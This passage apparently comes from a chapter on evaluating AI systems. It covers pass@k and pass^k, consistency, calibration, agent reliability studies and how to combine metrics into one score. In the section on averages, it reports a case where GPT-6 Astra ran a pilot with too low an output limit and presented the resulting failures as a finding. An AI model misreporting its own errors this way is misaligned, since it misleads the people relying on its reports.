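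Scoring groups of examples separately can also reveal shortcuts that a model has learned. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a test in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model may learn to treat words such as "not" as a sign of contradiction, so the paper divides the test into six groups, by the correct answer and by whether there is a negation. In the hardest group, there is a negation but the correct answer is "neither". BERT got 62.1% of this group right and a later model, RoBERTa, got 71.3%. One method for removing shortcuts raised BERT's score on this group to 73.9%, while another lowered it to 35.2%.

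That group has only 87 items, so each one changes the score by more than a percentage point, and a score of 62% has a standard error of about 5 points. Three methods tied for RoBERTa, each averaging 67 correct answers out of 87.

With many small groups, the lowest score will be low even if the system performs equally well on all of them. If a system's true accuracy is 80% on each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test inputs, the lowest measured accuracy will be about 69% on average. Testers can guard against this by choosing the groups before they see the results, reporting the size of each one and collecting more examples for the group with the lowest score. If that group's score stays low on the new examples, the system probably does perform worse on it.

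## Measuring whether a system repeats its successes and foresees its failures

The randomness that lets a repeated jailbreak succeed on a later try also affects ordinary work, so a system can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. Suppose an erratic agent has an 80% chance of success each time it tries any of ten tasks, while a steady agent always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Both average 80% on a test that runs each task once.

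### Counting successes over repeated runs

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. Testers average both over the tasks. Here are the values for five runs:

| Metric | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@5 | $1-0.2^5\approx 0.9997$ | 0.80 |
| pass^5 | $0.8^5\approx 0.33$ | 0.80 |

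Pass@k suits tasks where someone can easily check the result and try again. A developer with automatic tests for a piece of code should prefer the erratic agent, because it will almost certainly produce a working version within five tries. Pass^k suits work that takes effect without review, and *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for agents that handle customer-service requests. If five customers send the erratic agent the same refund request, it has a 67% chance of mishandling at least one.

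If each task comes up only once, both agents fail at two tasks out of ten on average. The steady agent is still easier to manage, because its operators can learn which two tasks it fails at and give them to a person, whereas the erratic agent may fail at any of the ten.

To estimate these metrics, testers run each task $n$ times and count the successes, $c$. For any $k$ up to $n$, they then average over the tasks:

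$$\text{pass}^k=\text{average of }\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\qquad\quad \text{pass@}k=1-\text{average of }\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a system succeeds in four of five runs at a task. The five runs form ten pairs. Six pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 0.6, and every pair contains at least one, so pass@2 is 1. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would instead give 0.64 for pass^2, and this shortcut overestimates pass^2 on average. Raising even the true success rate to the power $k$ gives pass^k only if the runs are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't.

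Applying the shortcut to an average over many tasks causes a larger error in the other direction, giving 0.33 for the steady agent, whose pass^5 is 0.80. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. A run succeeded only if the company's records ended up correct, with no unwanted changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of runs. If it had had that chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded all 20 times on almost none of them, but it did so on 47.5%. Like the steady agent, it failed mostly on particular tasks. The open model Qwen3.8-27B was more like the erratic agent. It succeeded on 51.7% of runs, and although it succeeded at least once on 89.4% of tasks, it succeeded all 20 times on only 10.9%.

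*FinancialAuditBench* (2026) contains a real case of two models with the same single-run score and different results over repeated runs:

| Model | Single run | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.13 |

GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks at least once than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but there were fewer tasks that it solved every time. GLM-5.2 succeeded on only 29% of single runs, but its pass^8 of 0.16 was also higher than Astra's.

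Astra was much more consistent on programming tasks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran seven models five times on each of 100 such tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9, while Astra's counts were 36 and 15. Consistency therefore depends on the work as well as the model, so buyers should measure it on tasks like their own.

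Vrdoljak and colleagues suggest Opus 5.5 for users who can check several attempts and Astra for users who need a single attempt to be right. Their results support the first suggestion but not the second. Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 26.6% of its runs and Astra on 23.4%, so a single attempt by Opus 5.5 at a new task is no less likely to be right. Astra's consistency helps users who repeat the same tasks and know which ones it can do. The comparison also slightly favours Opus 5.5, because the researchers reran 27 of its attempts that had hit a limit on steps or output, which a user would have counted as failures.

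Comparing total scores across repeated runs of a benchmark doesn't measure consistency, because good luck on one task cancels bad luck on another. In the same study, Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest total score of the seven models but the most variable scores on individual tasks. A benchmark that saves only one run per task can also record successes that wouldn't recur. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent using the model Sonnet passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

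### Outcome consistency

Outcome consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, success or failure, each time it attempts a task. If $p$ is the share of runs at a task that succeed, the task's score is $(2p-1)^2$. Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks.

A task scores 1 if all its runs end the same way and 0 if half of them succeed. The erratic agent gets $(2\times 0.8-1)^2=0.36$, and the steady agent gets 1. An agent that always fails also gets 1, so the metric is of little use without the success rate.

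The value of 0.36 applies when there are many runs per task. With five runs per task, the runs sometimes agree by chance, which raises the erratic agent's score to 0.49 on average. An agent that succeeds half the time would average 0.20 instead of 0, so scores based on different numbers of runs aren't comparable.

### Whether stated confidence predicts failure

Failures do less harm if the system can warn of them. Testers can ask a system how confident it is in each answer and compare its replies with the results. A system is calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual metric, expected calibration error, sorts $N$ answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

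$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar c_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$, $\bar y_b$ is the share of them that are right, and $\bar c_b$ is their average confidence. The Brier score here is the average squared difference between each answer's confidence and its result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Testers usually measure it with AUROC, treating right answers as the positive examples and counting ties as half.

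Suppose that three systems each get eight answers right and two wrong:

| Confidence in the right answers | Confidence in the wrong answers | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.19 | 0.16 | 1 |

The system that is always 80% confident has perfect calibration, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any system whose confidence always equals its success rate. The system that gives 95% and 20% has a larger calibration error but is far more useful. The system that gives 99% and 90% is overconfident, but a person who reviewed every answer below 95% would catch both mistakes.

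The Brier score can't distinguish the system with no discrimination from the overconfident one. Splitting it into parts does:

$$\text{Brier}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar c_b)^2-\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}(\bar y_b-\bar y)^2+\bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The first part measures poor calibration. The second, called resolution, measures how much the success rate differs between confidence groups. The third depends only on the overall success rate, $\bar y$. Resolution is 0 for the system that is always 80% confident and 0.16 for the other two. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), three ways of obtaining a model's confidence had calibration errors between 0.036 and 0.043, too close to rank them. But confidence based on consensus in the model's behaviour had more than twice the resolution of confidence stated in words.

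Testers should say which kind of confidence they measured. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that the probabilities a model assigns to its words can be well calibrated even when its stated confidence isn't, and users see only the text.

A system's stated confidence can be far too high. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), average confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, while the success rate was 31%. Lowering every confidence score by the same amount would correct the average, but it wouldn't change which attempts looked riskiest, so discrimination would stay the same.

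Poor consistency also limits how well anyone can foresee failures. Before the erratic agent starts, the best estimate of its chance of success is 80% for every task, so a forecast made then cannot separate its successes from its failures. Only signs that appear during the attempt, such as an error message, could help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training that rewarded a small agent for confidence that matched its results. The agent learned to recognise earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at the same task would fail.

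### Twelve metrics of agent reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) combines these metrics with others in a scheme based on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill. The scheme has four dimensions and twelve metrics, all of which run from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better.

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
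|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs end the same way |
| Consistency | Action types | Whether runs use a similar mix of actions |
| Consistency | Action order | Whether runs take the actions in a similar order |
| Consistency | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | Score when tools fail, divided by the clean score |
| Robustness | Environment | Score when data formats and tool interfaces change, divided by the clean score |
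| Robustness | Prompts | Score on reworded instructions, divided by the clean score |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, on tasks with a violation |

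The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, with 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. The second was the airline part of *τ-bench*, but they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. Each model tried each task five times. The researchers also tested five rewordings of each instruction, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of data. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

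Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on *τ-bench* and barely visible ones on GAIA. The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Robustness was often close to its maximum, and ranges from 0.84 to 0.99 across the 15 agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard. A third of the score therefore had little room to rise, which makes the slow progress look somewhat worse than it was.

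Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on *τ-bench*, but from a low level. For most models, leaving out the tasks they were least confident about raised accuracy no more than leaving out tasks at random. On GAIA, discrimination didn't improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models. Users of a model with good calibration but poor discrimination may know roughly how often it fails without getting any warning before a particular failure.

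Agents tended to choose similar types of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Weak models may also be consistent partly because they fail at the same tasks every time. On the dashboard, the least accurate agent solves 16.7% of tasks and ranks fifth of 15 for outcome consistency.

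The final version of the study corrected two problems in an earlier draft. The formula for outcome consistency had wrongly given a score of 0 to every task whose five runs didn't all end the same way. Agents could also get the answers to GAIA, for example from copies on the web. An agent that looks up the answer each time would seem both accurate and consistent.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limits. Their two benchmarks cover a narrow range of work, and they ran each with only one scaffold, the program that connects a model to its tools. The choice of metrics is partly subjective, and the safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. They set the temperature to zero where possible to reduce randomness, so agents may be less reliable at the settings people use. With only 26 tasks on *τ-bench*, a single task can change a model's accuracy by almost 4 points.

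The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors on GAIA. The later results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra show that a wide gap remains between succeeding once and succeeding every time. These results come from different tasks, so they can't show whether the gap is closing, and they don't measure calibration or discrimination.

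### Safety and autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score from how often an agent breaks a rule and how severe the violations are:

$$\text{safety}=1-\text{share of tasks with a violation}\times\text{average severity}$$

They leave this score out of the overall average because the worst violations are rare. If an agent behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1%, good scores on the other dimensions would hide the danger. They therefore set a separate, hard constraint against any decline in safety.

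This separation only partly solves the problem, because the safety score is itself an average. Severity is 0.25 for a low-level violation and 1 for the most serious kind. An agent that commits the most serious kind on 1% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits low-level violations on 4%. Anyone who wants to detect catastrophic failures should count severe violations directly.

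The researchers also think that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is only annoying when a programmer reviews every suggestion, but when an agent issues refunds on its own, its mistakes reach customers. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but the researchers consider it unacceptable as an autonomous system.

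They suggest that organisations require minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to live use. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly uses separate metrics and minimums that testers set before the runs begin. The right minimum depends on the purpose, and high consistency is sometimes a fault. For example, a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be of little use.

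### Whether better models make these metrics redundant

Reliability should be measured separately from accuracy because two models with equal accuracy can differ in reliability, as the erratic and steady agents do. Engineers can investigate a fixed set of failures and put safeguards around them, but they can't do this for failures that change from run to run. One objection is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable, since an agent that never fails gets the same result every time and its certainty is justified. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy but reply that current models are far from it, and that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve.

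The formula for outcome consistency shows how high accuracy must be before the objection holds. An agent with average accuracy $a$ can't score below $(2a-1)^2$ if $a$ is at least 0.5. At 80% accuracy its consistency can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, while at 99% it must be at least 0.96. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that autonomous agents in high-stakes settings need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to get there, but acknowledge they could be wrong. They expect progress to slow, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. If reliability instead kept rising in a straight line, it would reach 100% in about three years.

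Accuracy is a good guide to which agents are more reliable. On the dashboard, the rank correlation between accuracy and the overall reliability score is about 0.88. In *OpenGameEval* (2026), a test of agents that program games, the rank correlation between success on one run and success on all of five runs is 0.90. But accuracy doesn't show how often an agent will repeat its successes. The best model in that test, Claude Fable 5, succeeded on 65.5% of single runs but passed all five runs on only 48.8% of tasks.

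A buyer most needs another metric when the candidates have similar accuracy. Two agents on the dashboard have accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9%, but their outcome consistencies are 0.55 and 0.67. Two others both solve about 28% of tasks, but their Brier-based scores are 0.59 and 0.46. Someone choosing between such agents for work that no one will review should run each task several times and record the agent's confidence on each run.

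## Testing whether one score can stand in for several

A buyer comparing threat filters or agents may have clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, a flip rate and several measures of reliability for each candidate. There are two ways to reduce these to one number. The buyer can pick one metric and use it to predict the others, which works only if the metrics rank the systems in much the same order. The buyer can also combine several metrics into a composite score, which is always possible but requires somebody to choose the weights.

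### Whether one metric predicts another

To find out whether two metrics agree, researchers score a group of systems with both and calculate a rank correlation, which compares the two orders. Kendall's version looks at every pair of systems:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Spearman's version uses the difference $d$ between each system's two ranks. For $n$ systems without ties, it is

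$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Suppose a service ranks ten filters by clean F1 and again by the share of reworded threats they catch. The two rankings match, except that the top three filters are in reverse order. The metrics disagree on 3 of the 45 pairs, so $\tau$ is (42 − 3)/45, or 0.87, and $\rho$ is 0.95. Clean F1 is still a poor substitute here, because the service would only consider buying one of the top three, and of those, the filter with the best F1 catches the fewest reworded threats. For those three filters alone, $\tau$ is −1. Weak systems raise the overall correlation because almost any metric ranks them below good ones.

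Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the differences. If rewording halved every filter's catches, the correlation would be perfect even though every filter had become much worse. If all ten filters were about equally good, random errors in a small test would shuffle their order and make the correlation low.

A buyer can check a substitute metric more directly by using it to choose a system, then measuring how much that choice loses on the other metric. Filter A scores higher than filter B on clean F1, 62.5 to 60.0, so a buyer using clean F1 would choose A. But A catches 40% of reworded threats and B catches 60%, a loss of 20 percentage points. If the loss had been 1 point, clean F1 would have been good enough for this choice, whatever the correlation between the two metrics.

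*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), a 2022 project by Percy Liang and colleagues at Stanford, scored 30 models on several qualities and found that accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across models. Part of this correlation came from how HELM defined the scores. A model's robustness score on a question was its lowest score across the original and versions with changes such as typos. Fairness was scored the same way, using changes such as dialect, so a model that got the original question wrong could not do well on either measure.

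One exception was TNLG v2, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, which had the third-highest accuracy on questions about stories, 72.6%, but whose score fell to 38.9% with the altered versions. Higher accuracy went with better calibration on some tasks and worse calibration on others.

Metrics that differ only in detail can usually replace one another. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed HELM's later results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects. Four of the metrics there compare an answer with the key and differ only in how much extra text or odd formatting they allow. Within each of 83 groups of models, the paper compared rankings by three or four of these metrics. In 79.3% of the combinations, no two metrics disagreed about more than one pair of models in any subject, though many groups had only three to five models and so few pairs to disagree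 about. When the combination included response time or output length, the share fell to 4.3%, so accuracy evidently can't stand in for either of those.

A metric can also lose its predictive power as models improve. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks. On 29 of them, the leading models' scores had bunched so closely that small gaps were weak evidence of a difference in ability. Such a benchmark can't predict which leading model will do better elsewhere, even if it predicted well when scores were further apart. Few of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, so readers often can't tell whether two metrics really disagree.

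A high correlation also doesn't prove that either metric is valid. If two LLM judges both give higher scores to long answers, their rankings will agree closely whether or not the long answers are better.

### Equal scores, unequal work

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164.

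*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) then tested both models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Each model met 65% of the requirements on average, as their rough tie on the index had predicted. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two models' successors, which were also roughly tied on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 percentage points below Claude Fable 5.2, a gap the index had not predicted.

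These tasks come from a single organisation and reflect its standards, so another employer might find a smaller gap or one that favours the other model. But the two models' tie on the index did not mean they were interchangeable for Epoch's work. Other overall scores hide similar differences. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but call it bad at software engineering.

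### Whether robust training costs clean accuracy

Correlations across models are also weak evidence of what happens when a developer changes one model. HELM's models differed in size and training data, and a larger model with more data tends to do better at most things. A training method that makes a model more robust could still lower its accuracy on clean inputs.

Suppose, for example, that a threat filter can use two cues: the exact spelling of certain words, which correctly labels 97% of clean messages, and the general sense of the message, which correctly labels 92%. Senders can change the spelling but not the sense, because the recipient has to understand the threat. A filter trained on clean messages will therefore rely on spelling and score 97% on them, while one trained against attacks will rely on sense and score 92%. If a better filter could get 98% from the sense alone, the conflict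 would disappear. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the loss in accuracy comes from the task or from the limits of present methods.

The experimental evidence is mixed. When Jia and colleagues trained a network on film reviews with interval bounds, its accuracy under attack rose from 7.9% to 75.0%, but its clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Their training penalised the worst result that the bounds allowed, which can be worse than anything a real attack achieves. Some of the 8-point drop in clean accuracy may therefore come from training the network to be provably robust.

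Zhu and colleagues' method, which raised two models' clean test scores by 1.1 and 0.3 points, is also a form of training against attacks. During training, it makes small, harmful changes to the numbers that represent each word. These changes are milder than the ones Jia and colleagues guarded against, and the models had already learned from large amounts of text. The gains are small, but they show that robust training doesn't always reduce clean accuracy.

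Different kinds of robustness may also conflict. Kumar and Mishra suggest that training a model to be fairer could make it worse at handling new kinds of data, but they don't present this as a general finding.

How much a trade-off matters depends on how often attacks happen. If a share $q$ of the reviews in Jia and colleagues' test came from attackers, the ordinary network's accuracy would be $89-81.1q$ percent and the robust one's would be $81-6q$ percent. The robust network is more accurate when $q$ is above about 11%. Users cannot make this calculation if a developer reports only clean accuracy or only accuracy under attack.

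### How weights decide the winner

A composite of clean F1 and the share of reworded threats caught would give weight $w$ to F1 and $1-w$ to the other metric. Filter A scores $62.5w+40(1-w)$. Filter B scores 60 whatever the weights, because both of its scores are 60. A wins only if

$$w>\frac{20}{22.5}=\frac{8}{9}.$$

The service's managers don't have to agree on a weight. Unless one of them thinks F1 should count more than eight times as much as resistance to rewording, they should all choose B.

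This result depends on using the raw percentages. Many composites first rescale each metric so that the best system gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which makes metrics in different units comparable. Here are the scores when F1 has a weight of 0.6:

| Method | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw percentages | 53.5 | 60.0 | B |
| Rescaled, comparing A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| Rescaled, comparing A, B and C | 0.87 | 0.98 | B |

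With only two filters, rescaling turns both A's 2.5-point lead on F1 and B's 20-point lead on reworded threats into a lead of 1. Filter C flags nothing, so it scores 0 on both metrics and nobody would buy it. Yet including it widens the range of both metrics and shrinks A's rescaled lead on F1 to 0.04, which changes the choice between A and B back to B.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?*, propose a training method called S²R² that is meant to keep a model's summaries stable when the source text changes slightly. They score it with a composite:

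$$\text{risk}=0.8\times\text{change in meaning}+0.1\times\text{relative drop in ROUGE}+0.1\times\text{edit rate}$$

BERTScore between the summaries of the original and altered texts gives the change in meaning, and the edit rate measures how many words differ. Lower is better for all three parts. The table compares a small model, BART, with an older method, SMART, on a set of news articles. The last column is the unweighted average of the three parts.

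| Method | Change in meaning | Relative drop | Edit rate | Published risk | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S²R² | 0.2141 | 0.0185 | 0.4883 | 0.2219 | 0.240 |
| SMART | 0.2220 | 0.0125 | 0.4349 | 0.2223 | 0.223 |

S²R² wins by 0.0004 with the published weights and loses clearly with equal ones. If the other two parts split the remaining weight equally, S²R² wins only when the change in meaning has more than about 79% of the total. The researchers say they chose 80% because their method aims to preserve meaning, so the composite emphasises the quality they were trying to improve. That priority is reasonable for summaries, and it didn't guarantee a win, since SMART had the lower risk on another set of news articles. The researchers also call the score heuristic and accept that other combinations are possible. But the lead disappears when the weight on meaning drops from 0.80 to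 0.78, so it doesn't support a claim that one method is more robust.

Parts with equal weights can also contribute very different amounts to the composite. The relative drop and the edit rate both have a weight of 0.1, but the edit rate adds 0.049 to the risk for S²R² and the relative drop adds only 0.002, because edit rates are much larger numbers. Whatever the weights, a model that gave every article the same summary would have a risk of 0 as long as its ROUGE scores weren't zero, because all three parts compare a model's behaviour before and after the change.

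Dynaboard, an evaluation platform from 2021, let users choose how much weight to give accuracy, speed, memory use, robustness and fairness, and reordered its leaderboard to match. Adjustable weights suit a public ranking better than fixed ones, but they also make it easy for a company to search for weights that put its own model first. A claim to lead such a leaderboard therefore means little unless the company states its weights and gives a reason for them.

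Choosing which fields to test also weights them. GDPx covers eleven fields, including chip design and law. It leaves out government and real estate because its makers want to measure the work where they expect advanced AI to matter most. This gives no weight to government, the most relevant field for a city council choosing a model.

### Averages and minimum requirements

A weighted average lets a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, which is sometimes wrong. Hong, Burnham and Bye report that Epoch would have rejected or revised every task on which the leading models averaged 65%. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. Meeting the other requirements doesn't make a report with that mistake acceptable.

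Suppose two agents each do ten tasks with ten requirements per task. One meets eight requirements on every task. The other meets all ten on six tasks and five on the remaining four. Both average 80%, but only the second agent finished any tasks.

Minimum requirements prevent a high score on one metric from hiding a failure on another. If the messaging service requires a filter to catch at least half of reworded threats, filter A fails, no matter how high its F1 is. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average for a similar reason.

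Checking whether a filter meets a minimum takes a larger test than people may expect. B caught 30 of 50 reworded threats, a rate of 60% with a standard error of about 7 points, so its true rate could plausibly be below 50%. With 500 threats, the standard error would be about 2 points, and a 60% rate would be strong evidence that B's true rate is above 50%. A minimum also fails a filter at 49% and passes one at 51%, and it doesn't rank the filters that pass. It is therefore most useful for ruling out the few failures that nobody would accept however well a filter did otherwise, with a score or a cost used to choose among the remaining candidates.

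### Merging rankings and Arrow's theorem

Some researchers avoid the problem of units by merging rankings instead of scores. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) compare this to an election in which models are the candidates and tasks are the voters. They call a benchmark ordinal if it merges rankings and cardinal if it combines scores. Metrics can also be the voters, as in the analysis by Gordienko and colleagues.

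An obvious rule is to put one model above another if most metrics do. Gordienko and colleagues found that this can go wrong with only three models. These are HELM's results for the formal logic exam:

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

Lower is better for time and length. GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another on two of the three metrics, so none is the overall winner.

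In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other rule can avoid all such trouble. With at least three models and two metrics, a rule that merges rankings can't meet every condition in this table:

| Condition | A rule that breaks it |
|---|---|
| Every possible set of rankings gives one complete ranking without cycles | Majority vote on each pair |
| If every metric puts one model above another, so does the result | Listing models alphabetically |
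| The order of two models depends only on how the metrics order those two | Averaging each model's ranks |
| No single metric always decides | Ranking by accuracy alone |

Ranking by accuracy alone meets the other three conditions. In Arrow's terms, letting one metric stand in for the rest is a dictatorship, and only a dictatorship meets all three.

Leaderboards often average ranks, but Gordienko and colleagues show that adding a model can then reverse the order of two others. In world history, they ranked 15 models by their average rank on accuracy, time and length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all the others, Claude 3 Opus fell below GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude's rank on time by one place and left GPT-3.5's unchanged. They found such reversals in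 44 of the 57 subjects.

Like the theorem by Gösgens and colleagues on metrics for labels, Arrow's theorem is relevant only where its assumptions hold. One assumption is that the rule for combining metrics uses only rankings. On the formal logic exam, majority voting counts GPT-4's 25-point lead in accuracy over GPT-3.5 as one vote, and gives GPT-3.5 two votes for being 0.08 seconds faster and 0.17 bytes shorter. Few people would accept that trade. The theorem doesn't apply to a weighted sum of the raw figures, because the sum uses the size of each gap. A weighted sum can't produce a cycle, and adding a new model never changes the order of two others, but someone must decide how much accuracy a second is worth.

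The theorem also assumes that the rule must handle every possible combination of rankings, whereas real metrics produce more orderly ones. Gordienko and colleagues searched for cycles among accuracy and efficiency metrics and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. But across all their combinations of models, metrics and subjects, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. With one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, the figure was still 80.84%.

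Majority voting among an odd number of metrics never produces a cycle if their rankings are single-peaked. This means the models can be placed in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and ranks the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. In the exam on human ageing, a later version of GPT-4 ranked first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time and an earlier GPT-4 on length. The earlier GPT-4 ranked second on accuracy and time, so it beat each of the other models on two of the three metrics and was a natural compromise.

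Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking first whether the rankings fit single-peakedness or another pattern that guarantees a consistent majority ranking. If they don't, majority voting may still give one, so the tester should check its result directly. If that result contains a cycle, one model may still beat all the others. If none does, the tester can report the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, and choose among them according to the intended use. Of 80 datasets from another collection, OpenML, 40 gave a consistent ranking, 21 more had an overall winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist. Sampling error can also change the ranking. When the researchers redrew the MMLU questions at random, the original winner stayed first in 87.1% of samples on average, and the whole order stayed the same in 75.6%.

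Zhang and Hardt found, across 7 cardinal and 11 ordinal benchmarks, that the more the model rankings differ between a benchmark's tasks, the more its overall ranking shifts after changes that shouldn't matter. Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), a software package for measuring this, gives the addition of weak models as an example of such a change. A merged ranking is stable when every task ranks the models in the same order, but then any one task would be enough. It adds information when the task rankings differ, but those differences also make it fragile.

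Merging scores also gives developers a single ranking to manipulate. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's own datasets as one way to do this. It assumes that moving up in one task's ranking never lowers a model's overall place, so a developer risks nothing by training on that task. Under an ordinal rule, the easiest targets are tasks where many models have nearly the same score, because a gain of a fraction of a point can move a model up several places.

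Someone with too many metrics can also keep a few instead of merging them all. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose a small set that represents a large one. One of its conditions requires the smaller set to reflect a model's high ranking if a large enough group of metrics all place that model near the top.

### When one number is justified

When a service chooses one filter, it implies a view about which metrics matter more, even if nobody writes the weights down. Writing them down lets other people object to a particular weight and work out whether changing it would alter the decision. It is sensible first to drop any candidate that is worse than another on every metric, as filter C is here, and then to calculate the weight at which the remaining candidates tie. If they tie at eight ninths, there is little to argue about, but if they tie near one half, the decision depends on people's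 priorities, and the service should discuss those instead of the scores.

Weights are easiest to defend when they stand for something that people can measure or discuss. "How much should robustness count?" is hard to answer. "What share of threats will senders reword?" is a question about the world. Call that share $q$, and suppose again that a missed threat does as much harm as $c$ false alarms. On the 1,000 test messages, the expected harm is $5+c(25+5q)$ for A and $55+c(5+15q)$ for B, so B is better when

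$$c>\frac{5}{2-q}.$$

If nobody rewords threats, B is the better choice when $c$ is above 2.5, and if everybody does, $c$ must be above 5. Managers who think a missed threat is at least ten times as bad as a false alarm can therefore choose B without knowing $q$. This is a composite score of clean performance and robustness, but its weights have a meaning, and the result doesn't depend on rescaling or on which other filters are in the test.

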